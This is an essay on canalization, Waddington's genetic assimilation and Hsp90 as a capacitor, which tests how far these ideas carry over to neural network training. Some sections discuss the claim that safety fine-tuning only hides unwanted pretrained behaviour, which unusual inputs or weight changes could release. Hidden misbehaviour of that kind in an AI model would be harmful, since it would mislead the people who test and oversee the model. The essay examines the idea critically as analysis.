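# Where the canalization analogy to neural network training breaks down

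## Canalization, hidden genetic variation and the Hsp90 experiments

Canalization is the tendency of a developing organism to reach the same end result despite some variation in its genes or surroundings. The British biologist Conrad Waddington proposed the idea in the early 1940s. If a wing develops normally even with a genetic difference, natural selection has nothing to act on, and such differences can build up in a population for many generations. A heat shock, a drug or a damaged gene may then disrupt development and make some of them visible.

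People also apply this picture to artificial neural networks. A language model learns from a large amount of text, then gets further training meant to make unwanted behaviour rare. According to the analogy, the unwanted behaviour is still present underneath, and an unusual input or a small change to the network can bring it out. How far the biology supports that claim depends on experimental results, most of them from fruit flies.

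### Why normal animals look alike

An organism's genotype is its particular set of gene variants, or alleles. Its phenotype is the set of traits it develops, including its shape, size, chemistry and behavior. Geneticists call the usual form in nature the wild type, and they call an animal a mutant if it has an altered gene with a visible effect.

*Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm* recounts the two facts from which Waddington reasoned. Embryos form distinct types of tissue rather than a continuous blend, and wild-type animals look much alike despite differences in their genes and surroundings, whereas mutants vary. *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* explains that Waddington and others took this variation among mutants as evidence that a mutation of large effect disrupts something that normally limits variation. In 1942, Waddington wrote that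 development under natural selection is adjusted to reach "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions".

The fly's wing was one of Waddington's examples. He noted that very many genes affect its development and that he had described the abnormalities some thirty of them produce (Waddington, 1956). But a fly has two copies of most genes, and the mutant alleles are recessive, so changing only one copy makes little difference to the wing.

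In its strict sense, canalization covers only insensitivity that evolved because selection favoured it. *The phenotypic variance gradient* uses the word this way and uses "genetic buffering" for any inherited mechanism that holds a trait constant, whatever its origin. A trait can be stable for reasons unrelated to selection for stability, and observing that it is stable does not reveal why. Waddington knew that he was inferring the cause, and in his 1953 paper on the crossveinless experiment, described below, he wrote that natural selection "presumably" brings canalization about.

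There are also two kinds of canalization. Environmental canalization is a trait's insensitivity to its surroundings, which experimenters test by raising animals of one genotype in several environments. Genetic canalization is insensitivity to genetic differences, which they test by raising different genotypes in one environment. *Spontaneous Mutations Decrease Sensitivity of Gene Expression to Random Environmental Variation* measures environmental canalization as $1/V_E$, where $V_E$ is the part of the trait's variance that comes from the environment. A trait with $V_E = 0$ is the same in all conditions. The paper measures genetic canalization as $1/V_M$, where $V_M$ is the variance that new mutations contribute. A trait may be high on one measure and low on the other.

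Both measures concern variability, the capacity of a trait to differ when something alters it, rather than variation, the differences actually present. A stock of genetically near-identical flies in a constant incubator will vary little even if its development is fragile. Uniformity alone is therefore not evidence of canalization, and researchers must also disturb the animals or know how much they differ genetically.

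### Variation that does not show

*The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution* (Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla, 2007) cites estimates of hundreds of thousands to millions of DNA differences between unrelated individuals of one species, in both fruit flies and humans. The differences already present in a population, as opposed to new mutations, are its standing genetic variation. Cryptic genetic variation is the part of standing variation that has a visible effect only under unusual conditions.

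Nijhout (2025), in *Genetic assimilation, robustness and plasticity are key processes*, uses a mathematical model to show how a genetic variant can be present without making a difference. The model describes a network of chemical reactions that cells need for making DNA, among other things. Many of the network's products act back on its enzymes, and this feedback keeps important reaction rates nearly constant. An enzyme variant with 70% or even 35% of normal activity can leave the rate of DNA synthesis almost unchanged, so a graph of that rate against enzyme activity is nearly flat in this region. When Nijhout weakens one of the feedbacks, the flat region tilts, and the same variants now change the outcome. Selection could not favor the normal enzyme over these variants in the flat region, so mutations could accumulate there.

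### The crossveinless experiment

Waddington wanted to know whether selection could act on differences that only an environmental shock made visible. A fruit fly's wing has a few long veins with two short crossveins between them. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), he took pupae of a wild strain from Edinburgh, 17 to 23 hours after they had formed their pupal cases, and kept them at 40 °C for four hours. Of the 2,213 flies he scored, 747 (33.8%) had a gap in the rear crossvein or lacked it altogether, while no untreated fly of the strain had either defect.

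He bred two lines from the treated flies. He let only crossveinless flies reproduce in one line, and only flies whose wings had stayed normal despite the heat in the other. He gave the heat shock to the pupae of every new generation.

| Generation | Crossveinless after heat, line bred from crossveinless flies | Crossveinless after heat, line bred from normal flies |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation stock | 33.8% | 33.8% |
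| 3 | 22.6% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 23.5% |
| 16 | 84.9% | 6.7% |
| 23 | 96.7% | 13.6% |

Part of the jump at generation 5 came from a change in the treatment rather than from selection. Waddington had found that the shock worked best on pupae aged 21 to 23 hours and treated only pupae of that age from then on, which raised the frequency of the trait even in the line he was selecting against it. The trait also became more common again in that line after generation 16, for reasons he could not explain. The gap between the two lines was still very large by the end.

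He also examined untreated flies from the first line in every generation. For thirteen generations all of them had normal wings. A few crossveinless flies appeared in generation 14, and by generation 16 they made up 1–2%. From these he bred four lines in which 67% to 95% of the flies were crossveinless at an ordinary 25 °C without heat shock. At 18 °C the figure was 99% or 100%, which is surprising because the trait had begun as a response to heat.

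Waddington used the term genetic assimilation for a process in which a trait first appears only under stress, breeders or nature select for it, and it eventually appears without the stress. This process does not require the heat itself to have caused the genetic change. He explained that the Edinburgh flies already differed in many genes that affected their response to heat, and that selection brought the relevant alleles together in the same animals. The response to selection began at once, which points to differences present at the start. Crosses showed that many genes were involved, and so many helpful new mutations could hardly have arisen and spread in so few generations. *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* also quotes his argument that attempts to repeat assimilation from inbred stocks, whose members are genetically almost alike, "remained quite unsuccessful". However,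 Genes to Genomes describes a repetition of the experiments with modern sequencing, in which Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues found that new mutations can also drive the effect.

A threshold helps explain the result. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* describes a model in which a fly becomes crossveinless if the concentration of some activating factor, which varies from fly to fly, exceeds a critical level. Under normal conditions, no fly in the original population exceeds that level, but heat lowers it enough that some do. Selection then raises the average concentration over generations until some flies become crossveinless without heat.

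Waddington's numbers allow a rough estimate of the distances if the concentration follows a normal distribution. In generation 16, about 85% of heated flies passed the threshold, so the threshold under heat was one standard deviation below the mean. Only 1–2% of unheated flies passed, so the normal threshold was a little more than two standard deviations above the mean. The heat shock therefore shifted the threshold by about three standard deviations relative to the mean. If the shift was the same at the start, when 33.8% of heated flies passed, fewer than one unheated fly in a thousand would have passed, which is consistent with Waddington seeing none.

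### Hsp90 and the release of hidden differences

Waddington's heat shock disturbed the whole animal, so he could not tell which part of development it had upset. Nearly half a century later, Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist obtained a similar result by impairing one protein.

A protein is a chain that has to fold into the right shape to work. Chaperones help other proteins fold and keep them from clumping together. Hsp90 (heat-shock protein 90) is among the most abundant chaperones, making up as much as 1–2% of the soluble protein in an unstressed cell. According to Rutherford and colleagues, under ordinary conditions it mainly helps a particular set of "client" proteins. Many of these carry the signals that control when cells grow and what they become, and Hsp90 keeps them ready until a signal arrives. When heat damages proteins throughout the cell, Hsp90 binds to the damaged ones,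 which leaves less of it for the clients and weakens developmental signals.

Flies with such a mutation in both copies of the Hsp90 gene die, as *Organismal Roles of Hsp90* notes, so the experiments needed a milder impairment. Rutherford and Lindquist crossed flies from standard laboratory strains with flies carrying a mutation in the gene, which is called *Hsp83* in flies. Offspring with one mutant and one normal copy usually survive, but many client proteins work poorly in them. The drug geldanamycin, which blocks Hsp90 directly, had similar effects on flies with normal copies of the gene.

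About 1.7% of the crossbred flies had developmental defects, including deformed abdomens, missing eyes, and misshapen legs or wings, according to Nature's *These master proteins protect us from deadly mutations* (2026). More than 98% looked normal, so losing part of their Hsp90 was not enough by itself to deform the flies.

The type of abnormality depended on the strain. Lindquist told Harvard Magazine in *What Stress Reveals* that flies from England had "funny-looking legs" while flies from California had "funny-looking eyestalks". When the experimenters reduced Hsp90 again in the same strain, the same kind of abnormality tended to come back, and abnormal flies had offspring with similar defects. Random accidents in development would not be expected to run in families or differ by place of origin, so the natural reading is that each strain already carried its own silent alleles, which took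 effect when Hsp90 was impaired.

Rutherford and Lindquist then selected for the abnormalities, as Waddington had. In the best-documented case, they mated a single male with a deformed eye to a few normal-looking females of the same stock, and from then on bred deformed flies with one another. In the fourth generation they split the descendants into three lines selected for the deformity and three selected against it. Rutherford and colleagues report that 80–90% of flies in the first three lines had deformed eyes by generation 15, while almost none in the other three did.

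By then the Hsp90 mutation that had first exposed the trait was gone. Because it harmed its carriers, natural selection had soon removed it from all six lines, but the deformed eyes remained. Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006), in *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, crossed the mutation back into the selected flies and found that even more of them were deformed. So the selected alleles could produce the trait without the mutation, but normal Hsp90 was still partly suppressing it. This is another case of genetic assimilation, with a defective gene in place of the heat shock, although Nijhout calls the assimilation only partial.

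### The capacitor hypothesis

Rutherford and Lindquist proposed that Hsp90 stores and releases genetic variation, much as an electrical capacitor stores and releases charge. In this biological sense, a capacitor is a gene product whose impairment reveals previously cryptic genetic variation. While there is enough Hsp90, alleles that would otherwise disturb development have no effect, so they escape selection and accumulate. When severe stress ties up the protein, development becomes sensitive to these alleles. Most of the resulting changes will be useless or harmful, but if one suits the new conditions, selection can bring together the alleles behind it until the trait persists after the stress has passed.

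Carey and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary interaction between genes because severe stress lowers the available Hsp90 in every member of a population at the same time, whereas a mutation that exposes hidden alleles starts out in one animal. The hypothesis also leaves open why Hsp90 has this effect. Rutherford and colleagues think its original function was to fold and refold proteins, and that its control over variation may be a by-product. Hsp90 could therefore be a capacitor without canalization in the strict sense.

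Hsp90 also appears to buffer fewer traits than the metaphor suggests. *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90*, the companion paper to Carey and colleagues' study, counted bristles on flies with normal and with mutant Hsp90. The mutation hardly affected bristle counts that ordinarily vary from fly to fly. For one set of bristles whose number is almost always the same, the number of flies with an abnormal count rose from 8 to 35, and the defects were more severe. Differences in area between a fly's left and right wings did not increase. The affected traits behave as though they had a threshold, which fits the all-or-nothing deformities.

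Biologists dispute how to interpret these experiments. Some accept that hidden variation was released but have long objected that evolution could never use it, because deformities this large would be fatal handicaps in nature. Carey and colleagues tested this objection on the deformed-eye lines. The frequency of the deformity differed by up to 120-fold between lines, yet survival, fertility, lifespan and success in competition with wild-type flies showed no consistent difference between lines selected for the deformity and lines selected against it. These results contradict the claim that such changes must always greatly reduce fitness, but they don't show a benefit. Carey and colleagues say they cannot imagine an environment in which deformed eyes would help.

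Other objections concern where the variation comes from. Sollars, Lu and colleagues (2003), in *Evidence for an epigenetic mechanism by which Hsp90 acts as a capacitor*, obtained similar effects in an isogenic line, whose members are genetically almost identical and so should have had almost no hidden variation to release. They attributed the effects to epigenetic changes, which alter how cells use genes without altering the DNA sequence. *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* reviews evidence that impaired Hsp90 can activate transposons, pieces of DNA that move about the genome and cause new mutations. On either account, at least some of the abnormalities would be new rather than long hidden. There is also evidence that Hsp90 does not protect against new mutations in general, which bears on whether it hides genetic differences at all. The hypothesis still has defenders.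 *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* (October 2025) presents a reduction in eye size as a case in which the released trait was adaptive.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, the input numbers encode a piece of text and the output numbers are probabilities for the next word or part of a word. The calculation consists largely of repeated multiplication and addition, and the multipliers are the network's weights, of which a large model has billions. The full list of weights is the parameter vector, usually written $\theta$, which can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss, $L(\theta)$, measures how far its outputs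 are from the desired ones. The training program then computes the gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$, which gives how steeply the loss would rise if each weight alone increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. Practical training methods refine this rule, but they all repeat some version of it a great many times.

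Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes insults and bad advice as well as science and polite conversation. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained weights with different material and often a different loss. Developers may supply examples of the answers they want. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, people or another program score them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more probable. Fine-tuning usually involves far less data than pretraining, and each step changes the weights only slightly. The fine-tuned model is therefore a modified version of the pretrained one, in which new weight values have replaced the old.

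## The analogy stated as an argument, and what corresponds to what

A fine-tuned model that behaves well in tests resembles one of Rutherford and Lindquist's normal-looking flies, but the resemblance alone doesn't show what a disturbance would do to the model. To show that, the analogy needs premises that researchers can check in both flies and networks. The strongest form of the argument has five premises, each with a biological and a network version.

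1. There is a stock of hidden material. A population of flies carries many genetic differences that have no visible effect under usual conditions. A fine-tuned language model can still produce behaviour that it learned in pretraining but does not show in training or testing.
2. Something keeps this material hidden. In flies, Hsp90 or feedback among chemical reactions shrinks the effect of the differences. In a model, fine-tuning has built a suppression circuit, a set of learned components that keep the behaviour from reaching the output.
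3. Stress or novelty can disable whatever does the hiding. Heat, a drug or a mutation can do this to a fly. An input unlike those used in training, or a change to the weights, can do it to a model.
4. Many traits then appear at once. One chaperone buffers many alleles, so its loss exposes many of them together. One suppression circuit likewise holds back many behaviours.
5. Further selection can make the new traits permanent. Breeding turned deformed eyes into a trait that flies developed without the Hsp90 mutation. Further training that rewards a released behaviour would make it appear in response to ordinary inputs.

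If all five claims are true of neural networks, then good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, a single failure could bring out many unwanted behaviours at once, and later training could make those behaviours permanent.

Premises 1 and 3 already contain much of the safety concern, since a model may misbehave on a strange input regardless of what kept it well behaved before. Premise 4 depends heavily on premise 2, because if each hidden behaviour stayed hidden for a separate reason, a disturbance would tend to release them one at a time. Premise 5 is more independent, because training can in principle reinforce any behaviour that appears often enough to earn a reward.

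The argument requires only buffering, whatever its origin, and not canalization in the strict sense. Someone making it therefore doesn't have to show that selection favoured stability in flies or that training favoured it in networks.

### Who has argued this way

The biological half of the argument is common in evolutionary theory. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2025) states the first three premises. *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation* (2013) covers the fourth and fifth, describing a burst of new effects under stress, some of which may be useful.

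That paper also explains why the burst might matter for evolution. Some adaptations need several mutations that are each harmful without the others, so selection normally removes them before they can occur together. In the paper's model, selection against such mutations is weaker but not zero while they are cryptic, so they become more common than they otherwise would be. A population then holds an enormous number of possible combinations, and one of them may spread once a capacitor reveals it. Premise 1 can therefore hold even if the hidden material is not perfectly hidden.

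The argument is more informal for neural networks. Some writers on AI safety forums argue that safety training suppresses the expression of a behaviour but leaves its source in place, which amounts to the first three premises without the genetics. One version compares the model to a forest where decades of firefighting let fuel build up until a fire got out of control. Other researchers have applied the word "canalization" to networks or to learning, but for different purposes, and no single text appears to extend all five premises from flies to language models.

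The premises also leave open which part of machine learning corresponds to the genotype. It could be the weights of one model or, if training corresponds to development, whatever directs a training run. Or each trained model could count as one member of a population.

### Weights as genotype

A fly's phenotype depends on its genotype $g$ and environment $e$: $P = D(g, e)$, where $D$ stands for development. A model's output depends in the same way on its weights and input: $y = f(\theta, x)$. This suggests treating the weights as the genotype, behaviour as the phenotype and the input as the environment. Development then corresponds to the network's calculation of an output from an input.

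*The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) applies this matching to small, evolved networks that generate pictures. A network's connections are its genotype and the picture is its phenotype. The researchers varied single connections to see which features of the picture changed, and found that some features persisted down a lineage once they had appeared. One network contained a structure that produced a rudimentary face. In some lineages the face stayed virtually the same while other parts of the picture varied, and in others it changed dramatically. This is almost literally canalization in networks, but these networks descended from one another through mutation and selection, whereas a language model gets its weights from gradient steps.

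The analogy must distinguish two meanings of "environment". One is the conditions in which an animal develops, such as the heat shock Waddington applied to pupae while their wings were forming. The other is the selective environment, which determines which fully developed animals leave offspring. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015) studied the second kind in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*. They simulated networks of genes that regulate one another, and selected them for matching a target pattern that switched every fixed number of generations. In their comparison with machine learning, past selective environments correspond to training examples, and canalization to those environments corresponds to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its examples and does badly on new ones.

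For a language model, the training data and the loss correspond to the selective environment, and the input at the moment of use corresponds to the heat shock. The comparison by Kouvaris and colleagues also offers a rival explanation for bad behaviour on strange inputs. An overfitted model fails because it never learned a suitable response, even if it has no hidden behaviour to release. The two explanations call for different remedies. The usual treatments for overfitting are noise during training and a penalty on strong or numerous connections, and neither is aimed at a stored behaviour. Kouvaris and colleagues argue that the evolutionary counterparts of these treatments help populations adapt to new conditions.

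All five premises can at least be stated under this matching. A single model can have behaviours that ordinary inputs do not elicit, and a circuit could be suppressing them. An unusual input, or damage to the weights, could disable the circuit and release several behaviours. More training could then change the weights so that the behaviours no longer need the unusual input. The fit is still imperfect, because the crossveinless flies kept their altered wings for life after four hours of heat, whereas a strange input leaves a model's weights unchanged and its effect normally ends with the conversation. A single parameter vector also has no differing members, so "stock" in premise 1 changes its meaning.

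### Training as development

Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys. The ball stands for a cell, or sometimes the whole embryo, and each valley leads to one kind of tissue. The steeper the sides of the valley, the more reliably the ball returns to its course after a push. Gradient descent also moves downhill, over a surface whose height is the loss, so the analogy compares the training run to development and the loss surface to Waddington's landscape.

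Raju and Siggia (2023), in *A geometrical perspective on development*, set out what the landscape means mathematically. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be variables that describe gene activity in a cell. For a broad class of well-behaved systems, their change over time can be written

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\sum_{j} g^{-1}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_j}$$

where $V$ is the height of the landscape and $g$, called the metric, allows the path to wind rather than take the steepest way down. The low points are stable cell types. With the simplest metric the cell would follow the steepest descent, as the weights do in basic gradient descent.

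But the quantity that changes is different. A cell's gene activity changes as it develops, while its genes stay essentially the same and help determine the shape of $V$. Raju and Siggia note that mutations and outside influences alter the landscape itself. In training, the weights change. The training data, the network's architecture and the loss function determine the shape of the loss surface, so these would have to take the place of the genes.

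Work on mental illness has run into a similar ambiguity. Carhart-Harris and colleagues proposed the CANAL model, in which psychiatric symptoms are "canalized features of mind, brain, or behavior" (quoted in *Chronic pain as an emergent property of a complex system*) that have come to dominate a person's mental life. *The First Canal Paper*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the idea with the thought "I hate myself". If that thought is a deep valley, many situations will roll a person's thinking into it, and getting out is hard. Carhart-Harris and colleagues hoped the model would explain why people with one psychiatric condition tend to have others. According to *The entropic brain today*, psychedelic therapy may help by weakening the entrenched patterns.

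In this psychiatric sense, canalization is itself the problem. Premise 1 has no real counterpart there, since the symptom is visible and doesn't require a stock of hidden material beneath it. *The First Canal Paper* also asks why every disorder should come from too much canalization and none from too little.

Juliani, Safron and Kanai (2024) refined the model into Deep CANAL by borrowing deep learning's distinction between inference and learning. Deep CANAL has two landscapes. In the landscape of inference, the ball is the person's current state of mind and rolls over fixed terrain. In the landscape of learning, the terrain changes as the person acquires or loses habits and beliefs. A language model does inference with fixed weights when it answers a question, and training changes those weights. *The First Canal Paper* gives the example of a religious fundamentalist, who is doing inference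 when he moves from explaining Genesis to explaining Exodus and would be learning if he became an atheist.

The inference and learning landscapes can each be too canalized or not canalized enough, which gives four combinations. Juliani, Safron and Kanai tentatively place attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and autism in the combination with too little canalization in inference and too much in learning, because they associate both conditions with inconsistent use of mental circuits and difficulty in changing them. Too much canalization in learning here means that new experience changes too little. *The First Canal Paper* reverses this pairing in one sentence, but the passage it quotes on attention deficit supports only the version given here. The essay's author objects that other researchers treat autism as a disorder of overfitting, which would mean too much canalization in inference.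 The author also admits being unable to say what the dimensions or height of the mental landscape represent.

In machine learning, the landscape of learning has one dimension for each weight, and its height is the loss. Inference is harder to picture as a landscape, because developers do not normally build language models to descend such a surface while they answer.

In Waddington's landscape, the ball moves while the genes stay fixed, as a model's internal activity changes during inference while its weights stay fixed. *Natural Induction* also distinguishes state variables, which move over a landscape, from the interactions between them, which shape it, and illustrates this with a landscape in Waddington's style. On that reading, Waddington's landscape is closer to the landscape of inference, with the weights corresponding to the genes, whereas treating training as development makes the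 weights correspond to the ball.

### Disturbing a training run early and late

Training can still resemble development in one respect if a disturbed run tends to return to the result it would otherwise have reached. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, made two copies, and added a small perturbation to the weights of one. They then trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, keeping all other sources of randomness the same. Any difference between the final networks therefore came from the perturbation and how further training changed its effect.

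Their main measure was the loss barrier. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the final weights of the two copies, the barrier is the largest value over $0 < \alpha < 1$ of

$$L(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta')$$

This means moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measuring how far the loss rises above the level expected from the losses at the two ends. Kwok and colleagues count the two copies as lying in the same basin of the loss surface if there is no barrier, and in different basins if the barrier is large.

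In small image-recognition networks with random initial weights, changing a single weight before training was enough to send otherwise identical copies into different basins. The same perturbations had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large perturbations, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier between the copies. A gentler start to training and a wider, shallower network made the early phase more stable but did not remove the barriers, even together.

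Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would line up the copies' neurons, but the barriers remained, so the copies did not merely contain the same solution with their neurons in a different order. Their internal responses to the same images also differed, and the difference grew with earlier and larger perturbations.

Whether training is canalized depends on which result counts as the phenotype. The runs reached similar accuracy even after an early disturbance, but the disturbance changed which basin they ended in and some of their internal workings. Early training is nearly the opposite of the well-buffered paths that Raju and Siggia describe in embryos.

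Timing also matters in animal development. In the worm *C. elegans*, the anchor cell signals to a row of cells that can form the vulva. Raju and Siggia recount that when experimenters destroyed the anchor cell early, none of these cells took on a vulval role, but when they destroyed it late, the vulva developed normally. Waddington's heat shock also worked best on pupae of a particular age. In both the worm and the network, an early disturbance can redirect a process that later becomes settled. A process can settle this way without any hidden material, and an early disturbance can change its outcome without disabling a buffer.

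Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained network was generally more stable than training from random weights, but that more pretraining did not always help language models. They fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two tasks that require judging how one sentence bears on another, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. OLMo, a larger language model that they fine-tuned on mathematics problems, also became less stable with longer pretraining. In the analogy's terms, more pretraining does not always cut a deeper valley. However, these experiments measure whether two fine-tuning runs end in the same basin, not whether a behaviour from pretraining survives in either run.

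### Trained models as a population

Premise 1 has its ordinary biological meaning when applied to a population, because the members can differ in ways that do not show. Many separately trained models would differ in this way. The two copies in an early-perturbed pair from Kwok and colleagues score about equally well but work differently inside, and they might perform differently on an unusual set of inputs. This is close to cryptic genetic variation, with accuracy on the usual test as the visible trait.

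*Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* (Krauss, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 small networks, ten trained on images of handwritten digits, ten on clothing and ten on cursive Japanese characters. Each network started from its own random weights. After the researchers lined up corresponding neurons, networks trained on the same collection of images had more similar weights than networks trained on different ones, and this separation appeared within the first few updates. In another experiment, they kept the digit images but trained some networks only to classify the digits as odd or even, and the weights again grouped by task.

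These networks reached related results from different starting points, which looks like canalization. Krauss and colleagues draw a looser comparison with convergent evolution, in which organisms with different histories evolve similar forms because they face related constraints and selection pressures. But the researchers trained each of the 30 networks separately, so the networks are not a population shaped by inheritance and selection. The clustering also doesn't prove that the networks would return to the same region after a disturbance, because the researchers didn't test this by pushing them away from it.

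The missing inheritance is a serious problem for premise 5. Waddington's flies mated, and their offspring combined helpful alleles from both parents, but separately trained models do not reproduce. A developer can average the weights of two models, which is perhaps the nearest equivalent to mating, but simple averaging tends to fail when a loss barrier lies between the two. A developer can also select among models by keeping the best of several and training it further, but this differs from breeding because the others normally contribute nothing to the result.

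Premise 2 is also doubtful here. A difference between two models may go unnoticed simply because the usual test doesn't measure it, even if nothing inside either model masks it.

| Premise | Weights as genotype | Training as development | Trained models as a population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden stock | Behaviours one model can produce but does not show | Differences in training data or set-up that leave the result alike | Differences between models that score alike |
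| 2. Something hides it | Possibly a suppression circuit | At most, a tendency of the run to return to its course | Nothing required beyond a limited test |
| 3. Stress disables it | Unusual input or altered weights | Early disturbance redirects the run, with no buffer involved | Unusual input separates the models |
| 4. Many traits at once | Several behaviours in one model | No clear counterpart | Many models may differ, for unrelated reasons |
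| 5. Selection makes it permanent | Further training of the same model | No clear counterpart | Only if developers choose and continue models |

From here on, the weights stand for the genotype, behaviour for the phenotype and the input for the environment. No other choice of genotype gives every premise a clear meaning for the case that worries people, a single deployed model with behaviour its developers have not seen. The drawback is that one model replaces a whole population of flies, and gradient steps replace mutation and breeding.

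## A population with standing variation and a single parameter vector

In flies, the hidden material of premise 1 consists of differences between animals. A deployed language model has a single parameter vector, which every copy shares. How much of the premise still applies to a model depends on what the differences between animals contribute in flies.

### Why one genotype has no genetic variance

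The variance of a trait is the average squared distance of individuals from their mean. Geneticists divide the variance they observe, the phenotypic variance $V_P$, into parts:

$$V_P = V_G + V_E + V_{G\times E}$$

$V_G$ is the variance among the average trait values of the different genotypes. $V_E$ is the environmental variance, which here includes accidents of development that make even genetically identical animals differ. $V_{G\times E}$ is the variance that arises when genotypes respond differently to the same environmental change. If some genotypes are more common in certain environments, the formula also needs a covariance term. A population with only one genotype has one genotypic average and one pattern of response, so $V_G$ and $V_{G\times E}$ are both zero and all the variance is $V_E$.

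The bristle-counting study described earlier, *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90*, separated these parts. The experimenters crossed females from a nearly uniform stock with males from nine highly inbred lines, each descended from a different wild genotype. They raised the offspring of each cross in five vials at the same temperature, humidity and density, and scored ten males per vial. Offspring of one cross that had the same version of the Hsp90 gene were genetically almost identical, so differences among them came from $V_E$. Differences between the averages of the nine crosses were mainly genetic.

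A small example shows what release does to the genetic part. Suppose a population has five equally common genotypes with values $g = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$, and an animal's trait is $z = bg$. The number $b$ represents how strongly genetic differences affect the trait, so good buffering means a small $b$. The mean is zero and the variance is

$$V_G = b^2 \cdot \frac{4+1+0+1+4}{5} = 2b^2$$

With $b = 0.1$, the traits range from $-0.2$ to $0.2$ and the variance is 0.02. If stress raises $b$ to 1, the traits range from $-2$ to $2$ and the variance grows a hundredfold to 2, although no gene has changed.

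Now suppose every animal has the genotype $g = 2$. The same stress moves the trait from 0.2 to 2 in all of them, and the genetic variance is zero before and after. The animals may well look abnormal for the first time, so stress can reveal something new even when there is only one genotype. In the mixed population, breeding only from the animals at 1 and 2 would raise the next generation's average from 0 to 1.5, if offspring resemble their parents. Selective breeding can't increase the trait when all the animals have the same genotype, because any differences between them are accidental and their offspring won't inherit them.

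Lande's equation, a standard result in genetics, makes the dependence on variance exact. For one trait,

$$\Delta \bar z = V_G\,\beta$$

where $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in the population's average trait over a generation and $\beta$, the selection gradient, measures how steeply reproductive success rises with the trait. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) derives the version for many traits from the assumption that offspring resemble their parents on average. With $\beta = 0.5$, the mixed population would change by 0.01 per generation while buffered and by 1 after release. The uniform stock would not change at all. *The gene's-eye view of quantitative genetics* (2025) writes the genetic variance as four times the average of $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the frequency of one of two alleles. This is zero when every animal has the same allele at each gene, however strange the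 effects of those alleles might be under stress.

Natural populations contain genetic differences whose effects depend on conditions. Paaby and Gibson (2016), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, use the term conditional neutrality for an allele that affects a trait in one environment but not in another. They cite a study of nematode worms that located genetic differences affecting gene activity. The effect depended on temperature for 59% of the 308 differences that acted on distant genes, compared with 8% of the 188 that acted on nearby genes. Embryos of wild *C. elegans* strains also develop very similarly, but when experimenters disrupt an important developmental gene, more embryos die in some strains than in others. Comparing the strains reveals these hidden differences. Paaby and Gibson warn that geneticists who experiment on only one isogenic strain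 may get results that do not hold for the species.

Selection can also act on stored differences. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers let mutations accumulate in a bacterial gene for a yellow fluorescent protein, under conditions where the mutations did not affect how the protein worked. They then selected strongly for green fluorescence, and the populations with this stored variation evolved new adaptive forms. The variation existed before the selection for green fluorescence and consisted of differences among the bacteria, as the biological version of premise 1 requires.

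### Selection in nearly identical flies

Isogenic stocks have almost no genetic variance, so they provide a direct test of whether genetic assimilation depends on standing variation. If it does, stress should still change these flies, but selection should not make the change more common or remove its dependence on stress. Waddington's attempts with inbred stocks failed in this way. In 1959 Bateman repeated the crossveinless selection in an isogenic strain, and the trait neither became more common under heat nor appeared without it.

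The main contrary result comes from Sollars and colleagues. They started with a mutation that makes flies' eyes small, rough and easy to disturb further. They crossed it into a uniform stock for ten generations, producing a strain with more than 99% of its DNA from that stock. They then fed the flies geldanamycin, which blocks Hsp90. Six of the offspring, or 1.34%, had bristly outgrowths on their eyes, compared with fewer than 0.1% in the strain without the drug.

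Sollars and colleagues bred these six flies as three pairs and selected for outgrowths for the next twelve generations without giving any more of the drug. About 10% of flies had outgrowths after the first round of selection. This rose to about 65% by the sixth generation and stayed there until the experiment ended at the thirteenth. The result looks just like assimilation, even though the stock should have had almost no genetic variation for selection to act on.

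Sollars and colleagues proposed that low Hsp90 changes chromatin, the packaging of DNA that helps determine which genes a cell uses, and that offspring inherit the change. Mutations in several genes that maintain chromatin produced the same outgrowths. When they fed flies from the selected lines two drugs that alter chromatin, the share of offspring with outgrowths fell from about 65% to about 25% with one drug and 35% with the other. Selection against outgrowths also removed them within two or three generations, while Waddington had been unable to select against the crossveinless trait once he had fixed it. They took the quick reversal as a sign of the instability expected of epigenetic inheritance.

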